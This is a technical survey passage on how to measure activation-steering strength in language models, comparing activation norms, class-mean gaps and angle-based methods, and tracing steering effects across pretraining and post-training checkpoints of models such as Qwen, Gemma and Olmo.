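The gap between the mean activations for two contrasting sets of inputs can be a more useful unit of steering strength than the activation norm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text, along a fear direction to make it more willing to flag earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe. At layers 22 to 24, the average activation norm was 244 to 391, but the gap between the mean activations for frightening and neutral scenes was only 33 to 59. A steering vector as long as the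 average activation would therefore have been about seven times as long as the gap.

Zhou instead measured steering strength in units of the gap. A push of half a gap, or about 7% of the norm, raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%. A random direction of the same length had no significant effect. On an emotion recognition test, a push of a whole gap along the fear direction lowered the model's accuracy from 61% to 34%, where chance is 25%.

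At a single checkpoint, the norm and the gap differ only by a constant factor, so setting c to 0.07 gives about the same intervention as steering by half a gap. That factor can change between checkpoints. If the norm doubles but the gap stays the same, 7% of the norm becomes a whole gap. As with the outlier, the gap is the better unit if later blocks have adapted to reading the concept at its smaller relative size. But remeasuring the gap at each checkpoint requires labelled examples, while measuring the norm requires only unlabelled text.

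Even a well-chosen strength may have little margin for a change in norm. Raj chose strengths for four models that lowered scores on three benchmarks by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested them on new questions with the same models. Only 37.5% of the nonzero strengths chosen under the 1-point limit still had their effect and stayed within the limit. Under the 3-point limit, 72.7% did.

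### Why doubling the push doesn't double the effect

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how behaviour depends on α in a simplified model without normalisation, where each token's score is linear in h and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of class means, so adding α · v raises the score of token z by α · M(z), plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts that have the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. If p(z) is the token's original probability, its steered probability is

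p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. The table shows the result for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| α | Token A (M = 2) | Token B (M = 1) | Token C (M = 0) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 25% | 54% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 9% | 1.23 |
| 3 | 90% | 9% | 2% | 2.61 |

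As α increases, a token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M under the steered probabilities. That average rises with α, so token B first becomes more likely and then less likely. For small α, the loss increases by about α²/2 times the variance of M, which is 0.44 here. Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the increase in loss.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models. Most tokens related to the concept became more likely and then less likely as α grew, and the concept's presence in the output mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The loss rose quadratically near α = 0 and levelled off at large α, as expected from the limit set by normalisation.

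If the activation norm halves between two checkpoints, a fixed α acts roughly like 2α did. This could change the behaviour a lot on the steep part of the S-shaped curve, but on the flat part it would add little of the concept and could still damage the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss within a limit. Both steps depend on the norm, so the search has to be repeated at a later checkpoint.

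Stronger steering can also change the kind of effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Gemma feature that is most active when the model says it is only an AI. With a coefficient of −200, about 26% of the average norm, the share of answers with such disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%. The share of answers that spoke as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the vocabulary stayed as varied as normal. At −400, vocabulary variety fell to 36% of its normal level. If the norm halved, a coefficient of −200 might produce repetitive text instead of a coherent change of voice.

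The relative size of a push does not determine its effect either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared random directions with a combination of three features in Qwen. Both kinds of push made the activation about 1.5 times as long and gave it a cosine similarity of 0.64 with its original direction. The combined features produced meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 outputs, while the random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400.

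### Steering by angle

Some methods avoid choosing the length of the push. They turn the activation towards the steering direction until the cosine between them reaches a target γ, and keep the activation's length. If s is the steering direction and u is the part of the activation at right angles to s, both scaled to length one, the result is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (γs + √(1 − γ²) · u).

This formula has no α, so a uniform change in activation size between checkpoints doesn't change the turn. But the formula doesn't solve the outlier problem, because the cosine also depends on the outlier. In the example above, reaching a cosine of 0.18 with the steering direction requires a steering vector of length about 5 at the earlier checkpoint and about 18 at the later one.

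Aparin and Gaintseva tested the assumption behind these methods, that an activation's direction encodes concepts and its length doesn't. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on activations scaled to length one were about as accurate as probes on the raw activations, while probes that used only the length were close to chance.

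But keeping the length fixed damaged the text when the turn was large. If h starts at right angles to s, the fixed-length method at γ = 0.7 shrinks the part of the activation unrelated to the concept to 71% of its original length. Adding the steering vector until the cosine reaches 0.7 leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation about 1.4 times as long. Adding the vector this way often gave much lower perplexity. Scaling the fixed-length result by 1.2 also cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7, and the target concept scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

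Steering probably does less damage when the activation is longer because the updates from later blocks are smaller relative to the stream, so their reaction to an unusual input has less effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. That explanation does not fit models that normalise the input to each block, because the next block then receives the same input at either length. The effect of steering therefore also depends on how large the later updates are relative to the stream, and that ratio can change during training.

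### Steering at successive pretraining checkpoints

Most of the evidence above comes from comparing finished models, layers or tokens. Only two studies seem to have steered a model at a series of pretraining checkpoints, and neither reports directly comparing a fixed raw strength with one rescaled to each checkpoint.

In She and colleagues' study of CrystalCoder, steering towards anger took effect only about 68% of the way through pretraining. They applied a fixed strength of 40 in each of the top ten layers, so if the ten directions were identical and had length one, the total push would reach 400 by the last layer. If CrystalCoder's activations shrank during training, as those of the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B did in nearly every layer, the same strength of 40 would have become a stronger push relative to the activations. Because the response to strength is S-shaped, a gradual change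 in relative strength could then look like a sudden onset.

She and colleagues report that steering CrystalCoder towards correct answers lowered accuracy on four question-answering datasets at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. Steering too strongly could explain the early losses, but so could a noisy direction, since the direction also improved during training. There is no published curve of CrystalCoder's activation norms to test the first explanation.

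*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* rescales the strength at each checkpoint. It steers 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B with

h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where μ is the average norm of the last prompt token's activation in the model being steered. The researchers introduced μ because activation norms varied substantially over pretraining. They used directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour, and kept c and the layer fixed across checkpoints for each trait. Using the last prompt token keeps long first tokens out of the average, but μ still includes any outlier dimensions.

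With this rule, steering worked as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, at the first checkpoint where the model could write usable examples of a trait. The exception was the humorous trait, which had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished, post-trained model, though less strongly than later ones, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining vector. Results for Apertus 8B were similar, except that its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

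Rescaling may not explain the large gap between 0.22% and 68%, because the two studies used different models, traits and ways of finding the direction, and She and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before steering it. The persona study also used one value of c for all checkpoints, so its results don't show whether the best relative strength changed during training.

Post-training provides evidence that matching the norm does not guarantee the same effect. In Olmo 3, the same persona vectors for evil and sycophancy had weaker effects after direct preference optimisation, even though the push was scaled to each model's own norm. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) also found that this stage made Olmo 3 harder to steer. In the version trained for reasoning, the steering score fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. Changes in how later layers respond to a direction can therefore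 weaken or strengthen steering even at the same relative strength.
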